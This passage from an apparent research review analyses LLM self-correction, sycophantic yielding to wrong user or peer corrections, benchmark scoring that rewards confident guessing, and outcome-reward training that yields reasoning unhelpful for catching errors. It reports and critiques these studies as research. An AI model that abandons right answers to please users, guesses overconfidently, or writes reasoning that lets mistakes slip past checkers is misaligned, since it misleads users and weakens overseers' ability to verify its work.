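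| Method | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | +22.1 | +5.3 | +6.7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | +18.9 | +5.8 | +4.2 |
| RCI | +1.4 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Reflexion without tools | +0.7 | −18.8 | −10.1 |

In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that test its answer and then answers them. RCI asks the model to criticise and improve its output, and Reflexion reuses written comments from earlier attempts. All four methods ask the model to review its work, but their effects range from a large gain to a large loss.

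The gains on GPQA probably overstate how well the models corrected their errors. Their average accuracy before correction was 18.6%, while guessing among GPQA's usual four options would give 25%. Many of the original answers may have been incomplete or in a form that the grader couldn't read, and a second response could fix that without correcting any reasoning.

Tie and colleagues also measured repairs and spoiled answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three tests. They describe its repair rates under Chain-of-Verification as high and its spoiling rates as low. The last column below applies those rates to the accuracy that they report for Claude elsewhere in the paper:

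| Test | Accuracy before review | Repair rate | Spoiling rate | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 points |

Claude corrected the largest share of its errors on the test where it was most accurate, but its accuracy there barely increased. Ranking the three tests by change in accuracy, rather than by the share of errors corrected, would nearly reverse their order.

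Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 gained little from extra correction, which they attribute to it being a reasoning model with checks already built in. But it started above 90% on GSM8K and programming, so it had little room to improve there. On GPQA it started at 31%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gained much less, which gives their explanation some support. However, others usually class DeepSeek-V3 as a non-reasoning model, and Tsui found a blind spot in a later version of it.

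Review also uses more tokens per answer. On 150 problems from MATH, the model used 791 tokens for an ordinary answer and was right 68.5% of the time. With Chain-of-Verification, it used 2,019 tokens and was right 75.0% of the time. When told only to reason step by step, it used 1,804 tokens and was right 69.5% of the time, so longer answers alone don't explain the gain from Chain-of-Verification.

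### More recent models

Two studies from 2026 count spoiled answers as well as repaired ones. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on logic problems known as SAT, on BBEH, a collection of very difficult reasoning tasks, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A SAT problem asks for true or false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Finding them can be hard, but checking them is easy. Each cell below gives the repair rate and then the spoiling rate, worked out from the published outcomes:

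| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple-choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 15% / 24% | 12% / 35% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 14% / 24% | 20% / 38% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 1% | 22% / 7% | 11% / 8% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / 1% | 24% / 25% | 27% / 23% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 9% / under 1% | 25% / 3% | 16% / 27% |

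Gemini Pro was the most accurate model on every test, with scores of 97%, 81%, 84% and 34%. It had the highest repair rate on SAT, though it made few errors there, and the lowest on the open-ended BBEH tasks. Across the five models, the correlation between accuracy and repair rate was +0.92 on SAT, −0.47 and +0.59 on the two parts of BBEH, and +0.43 on Humanity's Last Exam. With five models, only the SAT correlation is statistically significant.

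Accuracy predicted how often models spoiled right answers better than it predicted how often they repaired wrong ones. On all four tests, more accurate models tended to change a smaller share of their right answers to wrong ones, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.93. One likely reason is that a weak model's right answers include more lucky guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right after the review on 12% of the questions it had first got wrong and only 23% of those it had first got right. Its second answers were therefore not much better than new guesses, and some of its repairs were probably luck.

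These figures have limits beyond the small number of models. The Gemini Pro row uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and BBEH but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro for Humanity's Last Exam. Stav and colleagues also compared the reviewed answers only with first answers, so we can't tell whether a review works better than using the same computation to answer again and take a vote among the answers.

How often models corrected their errors depended more on the type of task than on the model. Every model repaired at least about half of its errors on SAT, but no more than 27% on any other test. Within BBEH, tasks whose answers language models rated as easier to check tended to gain more from review (rank correlation 0.65).

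Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with publicly available weights. Reviewing every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. Here are some of the individual results:

| Test and model | Accuracy before review | Repair rate | Spoiling rate | Change |
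|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, OLMo 3.1 32B | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 points |

On BoolQ, Llama corrected a larger share of its errors than OLMo did, but lost accuracy because it also changed more right answers to wrong ones. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 of its 99 errors but changed 31 of its 1,220 right answers to wrong ones. The GSM8K rows show no consistent relation between accuracy and correction rate, although Zhang chose these examples to illustrate different outcomes, not to represent all the models.

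The 25.5-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B is particularly doubtful because the model starts at 17.4%, while Tie and colleagues report 81.6% for it on GSM8K and Zhu and colleagues report 77.9%. Many of its first answers in Zhang's experiment may have been cut short or unreadable, in which case the review mostly gave the model another chance to finish. Cut-offs did affect Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which reached the length limit while reasoning in about half of its first attempts.

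The wording of the request also affected the results. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reviewing the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while stronger encouragement to switch answers led models to change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that stronger models abandoned right answers more often than weaker ones when told only that they were wrong, but it tested just 20 right answers per model. A strong model that rarely abandons right answers under a neutral request may therefore do so more often under a more insistent one.

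None of these experiments on unaided review includes the leading models of late 2026. *CCTU* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on using software tools, but gave them detailed feedback about each error. Their repair rates ranged from 19% for OpenAI's o3 to 65% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Deciding when to review

A model could fix some of its errors with less risk to its correct answers if it reviewed only the answers likely to be wrong. Zhang trained a separate program to select answers for review, using signals from the model's first answer such as its confidence. Qwen2.5-7B answered 80.8% of the BoolQ questions correctly before review, 72.3% after reviewing every answer, and 86.0% after reviewing only those the program selected.

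The program was less useful on Corr2Cause, where it left Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy at 56.1%, while reviewing every answer raised it to 83.7%. Zhang also warns that some versions of the program may have used the test questions to set their cut-offs, which would exaggerate its successes. A developer who wants to use self-correction would need to measure how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right answers it spoils, on the intended task and with the exact prompt the model will receive.

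## Do more accurate models make good use of correction from outside?

A model that overlooks its own mistake may still fix it when a person or another model points it out. But outside corrections can also be wrong, so a correctable model has to give up wrong answers when given good reasons without abandoning right answers when given bad ones.

A model that always yields accepts wrong corrections as readily as right ones. Suppose it gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a reviewer disputes all 100, offering the right answer where the model was wrong and a wrong answer where it was right. The model ends up with 20 right answers. A model that never yields keeps its 80, and a model that could judge the reviewer's reasons might reach 100. In a study that offers only right corrections, a model that always yields would look the same as one with good judgement.

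Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found a real model that comes close to always yielding. Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. The peers gave no reasons. These are the results when all six peers agreed:

| Model | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right | Right answers abandoned when peers were wrong |
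|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% | 79.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.9% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.0% | 18.4% |

Of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B would rank best in a study of accepted corrections and worst in a study of abandoned answers. Gemma 2 9B mostly ignored its peers, whether they were right or wrong.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct, but their baseline exaggerates the difference. In the baseline, three of the six peers already gave the right answer, while the other three each gave a different wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 55.6% of its errors in this baseline, so unanimously correct peers could raise that rate by at most 44.4 points. It abandoned only 4.1% of its right answers, so that rate could rise by up to 95.9 points. Without comparison to the baseline, the difference is much smaller: the four models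 together abandoned 62.9% of their right answers and corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones. The questions the models got wrong were also probably harder.

### Good feedback that models don't use

The early experiment by Tyen and colleagues made outside help look promising. Models repaired mistakes when given their locations, and performance improved on all five reasoning tasks. A small classifier trained on other kinds of data also found mistakes better than a large model prompted to look for them, so the help didn't have to come from someone who knew the answer.

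Later work found that even accurate, detailed feedback often fails to correct a model's errors. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten rounds of feedback on each wrong answer in nine tasks. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the best feedback, using the answer key and, where available, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer. The models improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the sound feedback.

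o4-mini classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten rounds on four of the tasks. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them to Claude failing to use clear and accurate feedback. These percentages cover only the errors that remained, so they don't measure how often feedback works. A model that fixed 99 of 100 errors and ignored the feedback on the last one would score 100%. Faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain much of the remaining error, since different models kept failing different questions.

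Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer and more powerful models may be more receptive to good feedback. They compared giving a model detailed feedback with only telling it that its answer was wrong. On AIME, detailed feedback added 33.3 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 26.7 for both Llama 4 Maverick and the older Llama 3.3 70B. AIME has only 30 problems, so Scout's advantage is two problems. On GPQA, Scout gained 13.1 points, Maverick 10.6 and Llama 3.3 6.6. Maverick was the strongest of the three, but it had already reached 85.9% on GPQA without detailed feedback, so it had little room to gain. The comparison shows some advantage for newer models but doesn't show that more accurate ones use feedback better.

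A gain in points can also hide better use of feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports how often a large and a small model fixed a faulty response with and without a user's feedback. The last column shows what share of the problems left without feedback the feedback resolved:

| Examples and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Share of remaining problems resolved |
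|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Planted faults, small | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
| Natural faults, large | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Natural faults, small | 26% | 53% | 36% |

The small model gained far more percentage points from correction, which the paper emphasises. But the large model resolved a larger share of the problems it couldn't fix alone, even though those problems were probably harder. This is evidence that a stronger model makes better use of good corrections, although it comes from only two models and the study didn't test bad corrections in the same way.

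### Reasoning passed from one model to another

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, tested both requirements with written reasoning. Four sender models solved questions step by step. Seven other models, the receivers, answered alone and then again with a sender's reasoning. Each sender also rewrote its reasoning to include a fatal error, and the researchers gave the receivers this version for questions they had answered correctly alone.

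The questions came from GSM8K, SVAMP (math word problems), ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). For these tests, the researchers kept only questions that all four senders had answered correctly. This should remove most faulty answer keys, since all four senders would have had to give the same wrong answer as the key. Here are the results on two of the benchmarks:

| Receiver | GSM8K: score alone | Errors repaired | Right answers lost | ARC: score alone | Errors repaired | Right answers lost |
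|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.8% | 64% | 54% | 69.2% | 60% | 26% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.9% | 81% | 51% | 77.8% | 64% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 59% | 60% | 76.8% | 60% | 33% |
| Falcon3-10B | 17.4% | 49% | 61% | 89.3% | 54% | 34% |
| Gemma3-12B | 19.4% | 62% | 63% | 6.6% | 95% | 18% |
| Phi4-14B | 54.7% | 99% | 27% | 97.1% | 69% | 16% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 36.5% | 99% | 36% | 95.9% | 45% | 36% |

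On GSM8K, the two most accurate receivers did best on both repaired errors and lost answers. Across all seven receivers, accuracy correlated with repaired errors at +0.71 and with lost answers at −0.82, though only the correlation with lost answers is statistically significant. On SVAMP the correlations were weaker, at +0.28 and −0.59.

The ARC results depend heavily on Gemma3-12B. On its own, it answered only 50 of 757 questions correctly, far fewer than the quarter it would get by guessing among four options, probably because it often gave its answer in a form the grader couldn't read. If so, the sender's reasoning may have helped mainly by prompting a readable answer, and the 95% repair rate is inflated. With Gemma3-12B included, the correlation between accuracy and repair on ARC is −0.86, which would suggest that accurate models make worse use of good reasoning. Without Gemma3-12B, it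 is −0.24. On CommonsenseQA, where Gemma3-12B did no better than guessing, leaving it out changes the correlation from −0.64 to +0.25.

Llama3.1-70B's 45% repair rate on ARC is also uncertain, because the model made only 31 errors. The finding that it lost 36% of its right answers is much more reliable, because it is based on 726 questions. Phi4-14B was almost equally accurate on ARC but lost only 16% of its right answers, so two models with nearly the same score can differ greatly in how easily bad reasoning misleads them.

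The GSM8K scores also warrant some caution. Llama 3.1 70B solved barely a third of these problems alone, although the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, one of the senders, had solved them all. The senders worked step by step, whereas the receivers probably had to answer immediately. Many of the "repairs" may therefore show only that a model can finish a calculation that another model has written out.

Two of the published GSM8K figures are also hard to reconcile. According to the paper, Falcon3-10B reached the sender's conclusion on 97% of all 1,319 problems. But it failed to repair about half of its 688 errors on problems that every sender had solved. That makes about 350 disagreements with the sender, so its agreement rate could be at most 73%. The two measurements may have used different versions of the reasoning, for example with and without the final answer.

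The loss rates also reflect more than persuasion. The researchers told receivers to use the logic provided, so a receiver that followed bad reasoning was also following instructions. One sender, DeepSeek-R1, often returned correct reasoning when asked to corrupt it, which lowered the average loss for every receiver.

The current version of this study doesn't report whether verifiability and accuracy are correlated, though other work has cited it as finding no link. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude more cautiously that how a model does on standard tests by itself doesn't imply how it will do in a transfer. Their main example is about size, since the largest receiver isn't the most resistant to bad reasoning. They use "verifiability" to mean how often a receiver reaches the sender's conclusion, right or wrong, whereas error verifiability concerns whether an explanation helps a reader judge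 an answer.

### Accurate models hold on to more of their answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tests most directly whether accuracy protects against such pressure. The study used 23 open models with 14 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question alone and was then told that a group of other models unanimously preferred a different answer. In each case, exactly one of the two answers was correct.

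More accurate models kept more of their right answers when given wrong corrections (correlations of +0.67 on MMLU and +0.51 on GPQA), but they also accepted fewer right corrections (−0.42 and −0.32). With 23 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.41 to be statistically significant, so the evidence that accurate models resist right corrections is much weaker than the evidence that they resist wrong ones.

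Weaker models could look more easily misled because more of their right answers are lucky guesses, which may be easier to overturn. Hussain and Nielbo therefore repeated the analysis using only right answers that a model had also kept when a single peer disagreed. More accurate models still gave in less often, and the correlation between accuracy and giving in was −0.62 on MMLU and −0.40 on GPQA.

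Faulty answer keys could explain some of the apparent resistance to valid corrections. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong, and every model answers those questions correctly but is marked wrong. Suppose also that each model accepts 60% of valid corrections and 25% of invalid ones. A model with a recorded accuracy of 65% would then appear to accept 57% of valid corrections, and one with 85% would appear to accept 53%. The rate is lower for the more accurate model only because a larger share of its recorded errors are actually right answers. The gap could be wider if its real errors are on harder questions.

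There is also a simple reason why accurate models might be stubborn about both right and wrong answers. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measure how strongly a model prefers a true answer to a false one by its margin:

$$S=\log P(\text{true})-\log P(\text{false})$$

A model switches from the true answer to a false one when pressure pushes the margin, the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities, below zero. If the model gives the true answer a probability of 90% and the false one 10%, the margin is about 2.2, and a push of 1 lowers the probability of the true answer only to about 77%. At 60% and 40%, the margin is about 0.4, and the same push makes the model switch. For the same reason, a model that gives a false answer a high probability would tend to keep it even when the correction is right.

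De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models on questions they had answered correctly. Among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones had bigger margins and gave in less often. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that larger models gave in up to 81.4% less than smaller ones from the same family. Both results concern size, which is only a rough substitute for accuracy. De Marez and colleagues also didn't test whether the larger models rejected valid corrections.

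Telling a model to be firmer usually makes it reject more wrong corrections, but also more right ones. Hussain and Nielbo tried five instructions that required an immediate answer. The strongest, which asked the model to reflect, raised the share of right answers kept on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered the share of right corrections accepted by 15.3 points. Even an instruction they wrote to improve both had this effect. A model that can't check the question itself can't tell whether the group correcting it is right.

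### Checking again instead of giving in

Hussain and Nielbo found that when models had to reason before answering, they got better at both keeping right answers and accepting right corrections, but only on subjects where they could work out the answer. In mathematics and the physical sciences, reasoning raised the share of right answers kept by 7.2 points and the share of right corrections accepted by 9.6. On MMLU subjects that depend mainly on recall, it changed neither measurably. On GPQA's harder science questions, which these models seldom solved, reasoning helped them keep right answers but made them accept fewer right corrections. The models seem to benefit on both measures only when they can complete a sound check, which is one way greater ability could improve the use of corrections.

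*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also found that written reasoning protected right answers more than wrong ones, although models still abandoned some right answers.

The length of the reply matters for the same reason. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told four small models, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With replies of up to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong MMLU answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. These are the results with the longer limit:

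| Test and model | Accuracy before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen3-8B | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 points |
| MMLU, Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |
| MMLU, OLMo 2 7B | 59.0% | 33.7% | 19.7% | +2.2 points |
| ARC, Qwen3-4B | 85.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 points |
| ARC, OLMo 2 7B | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 points |

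On both tests, the more accurate models abandoned fewer right answers, and both Qwen models corrected more wrong ones than OLMo did, but three models are too few to establish a trend. As with unaided review, a more accurate model also has more right answers to lose. Given the rates at which OLMo corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones on ARC, its accuracy would have risen only if it had started below 74.2%. It started slightly above that, so its accuracy fell slightly.

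Lee's models also had to give their original answers without written reasoning. Some of their corrections may therefore have come from the chance to reason rather than from the challenge. The study did not include a comparison in which the models reasoned without being challenged.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation with and without the user's challenge. They tested 11 recent commercial models, six of them on arithmetic problems with known answers. When a fairly confident user asserted the opposite answer, the challenge made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. It made Claude Haiku 4.5 give up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

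Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 responded differently to pressure. Sonnet wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies without a challenge, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. When Haiku replied to the fairly confident user without visible calculations, it changed its answer 98% of the time. Sonnet is generally the more capable model, so this fits the idea that more capable models make better use of challenges. But this is only one pair of models, and the test doesn't give comparable accuracy scores because the researchers adjusted the problems to each model's range of uncertainty.

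Which models yield most easily depends on how the user challenges them, even when every change of answer is counted, right or wrong. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its judgement 38 points more often when a user confidently stated the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed its answer. Across ten models, rankings under stated opinions and under polite disputes had an average correlation of −0.01. A study that uses only one kind of challenge could therefore find a link between accuracy and resistance that would not appear with another kind.

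## Does training for accuracy make errors harder to catch?

Most of the comparisons so far involve finished models, whose behaviour depends partly on what developers rewarded during training. Rewarding only right answers could train a model to guess confidently or to write solutions that few readers can follow.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on most benchmarks even a random guess would score higher on average than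 declining.

The researchers propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a confidence threshold t, which the question would state openly. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

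Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and has no idea about the other 40. If it guesses, it gets about ten more right and 30 wrong:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it declines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 |
| 1 point (t = 50%) | 40 | 60 |
| 3 points (t = 75%) | −20 | 60 |

Without a penalty for errors, the version with 30 wrong answers ranks above the version with none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding a few tests for made-up answers won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

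Their argument explains why a developer who wants a high score would train a model to guess. They support it with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but not with an experiment that trains models under different scoring rules. The argument also doesn't explain overconfidence. A benchmark that ignores confidence gives a correct answer the same point whether the model reports 25% or 100% confidence, so a model could guess every time and still report its confidence accurately without losing points. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept the argument and add a simpler reason for poor calibration: developers optimise what they measure, and they seldom measure calibration.

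### Confidence before and after post-training

Training encourages a base model to be calibrated, because it rewards giving high probability to the words that actually come next. If the model's probabilities were consistently too high or too low, rescaling them would improve its training score, so Kalai and colleagues expect training to remove most of that error. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 tested calibration using the probabilities the model gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

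A later paper, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), found that base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, so good calibration didn't require a capable model. It also compared three versions of Mistral-7B and concluded that post-training can break calibration. However, base models were badly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering. If a base model answers immediately and a post-trained model reasons first, part of the difference in their calibration would therefore come from reasoning rather than post-training.

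The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in that format, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that these models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. This resembles the self-correction blind spot that Tsui found.

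Results also differ between kinds of post-training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), a version of Mistral-7B trained on example answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.863 on GSM8K, 0.095 on SciQ and 0.163 on CommonsenseQA. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, the figures were 0.870, 0.085 and 0.177. Accuracy plus ECE stayed between 0.94 and 0.98. This suggests that the model's stated confidence was around 95% on nearly every question both before and after DPO, so DPO didn't cause the overconfidence.

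*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on correct answers increased overconfidence. Training Qwen3-8B on mathematics improved its accuracy, but also raised its average confidence and increased its calibration error on AIME competition problems from 0.312 to 0.362.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) offers an explanation. Suppose a model judges whether its own answer is correct, and answers of this kind are correct 70% of the time. If it learns by imitating labelled examples, its best strategy is to give "yes" a probability of 70%. If it instead gets one point for each correct judgement, saying "yes" with 70% probability scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while always saying "yes" scores 0.70. Training on this reward therefore pushes moderate probabilities towards certainty.

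To test this, they trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data from seven tasks. They measured confidence by the probability of the chosen option or, for open questions, the probability of "yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average ECE | Average AUROC | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.773 |
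| Example answers | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.897 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.799 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.629 |

Xie and colleagues claim in their summary that reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable, but in their table ECE fell with both, and average AUROC fell only with DPO. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, and the reinforcement learning figures fit this explanation closely, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. The released model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures the effect of further training, not of the original round.

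The clearest warning in the study comes from GSM8K, where DPO raised accuracy from 92.5% to 93.8% and improved ECE from 0.069 to 0.047, but lowered AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629. The model's confidence became much less useful for finding its 82 remaining errors, which accuracy and ECE alone would not have shown.

Training on example answers gave the highest average accuracy as well as the best calibration and discrimination, so the two goals didn't conflict here. But the examples came from the same seven tasks as the test and included practice in judging answers, so the benefit might be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. The training also gave users more control over how often the model looked up documents, which it did whenever its confidence on a trivia question fell below a cut-off. For the released model, raising the cut-off from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25.0%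 to only 30.6%, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0% or 100%. After training on examples, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers commonly train reasoning models by letting them write out their reasoning and rewarding them if a program finds the final answer correct. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is clear, complete or even relevant. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to the reasoning as accuracy rises.

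Their first measure, causal importance, shows whether the reasoning affects the model's answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token and force the model to answer early. If p_k is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after k of T tokens, then

$$\text{causal importance}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the early and final probabilities are. A score of zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

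The other measure, sufficiency, shows whether the reasoning is enough to reach an answer without the question. The researchers delete the final answer from the reasoning and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On the tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. On one task that involves rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids to check.

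However, higher accuracy often came with clearer reasoning. Across the tasks, gains in accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 with gains in sufficiency, but only 0.17 with gains in causal importance. Sufficiency improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Where accuracy rose by less, sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks.

Yu and colleagues then added either sufficiency or causal importance to the reward. Both measures generally improved, and final accuracy was about the same as with the answer-only reward. Showing the model worked examples before reinforcement learning helped even more. On eight tasks where the reasoning had been nearly useless, 512 examples from OpenAI's o3-mini raised final sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.75. Accuracy also rose well above the roughly 0.3 that the model reached without the examples.

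None of this measures how many errors a checker would catch, and a high sufficiency score can even mean that the checker missed one. In the earlier problem about 12 boxes of 6 pens, suppose a model adds the 10 pens that the shop gives away and gets 82. Without the question, GPT-4o-mini would follow the reasoning to 82. With the question, it would get 62 if it checked carefully, and sufficiency would be 0 because the two answers differ. If it missed the mistake and got 82 again, sufficiency would be 1. On wrong answers, a reward for sufficiency could therefore favour mistakes that the checker misses. The study does show that training can raise accuracy without producing reasoning worth checking, and that this is fairly easy to change in small models.

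### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that stated confidence counts. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

$$\text{reward}=y-(q-y)^2$$

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

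$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer with the highest probability p of being right, which makes p² as large as possible, and by reporting that probability as its confidence (q = p), which removes the penalty. When p is 60%, reporting 60% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.36, while reporting 100% gives 0.20. Rewarding the Brier score alone would be risky, because a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence, a strategy that gets no reward when correctness is rewarded too.

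The researchers trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. In some of the HotpotQA questions they had removed the paragraphs that held the answer, so that the model would face real uncertainty:

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
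| | Accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Accuracy and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests, after HotpotQA training | No training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Accuracy only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | Accuracy and confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | No training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| | Accuracy only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | Accuracy and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
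| Five other tests, after mathematics training | No training | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| | Accuracy only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | Accuracy and confidence | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

With the accuracy-only reward, accuracy and ECE on HotpotQA add up to 1.00, so the model's stated confidence must have been near 100% on almost every question. Its ECE still improved, from 0.53 to 0.37, because it got more answers right. On the six other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, the same overconfidence made ECE worse. However, the base model's AUROC was already close to chance, so its confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones even before this training.

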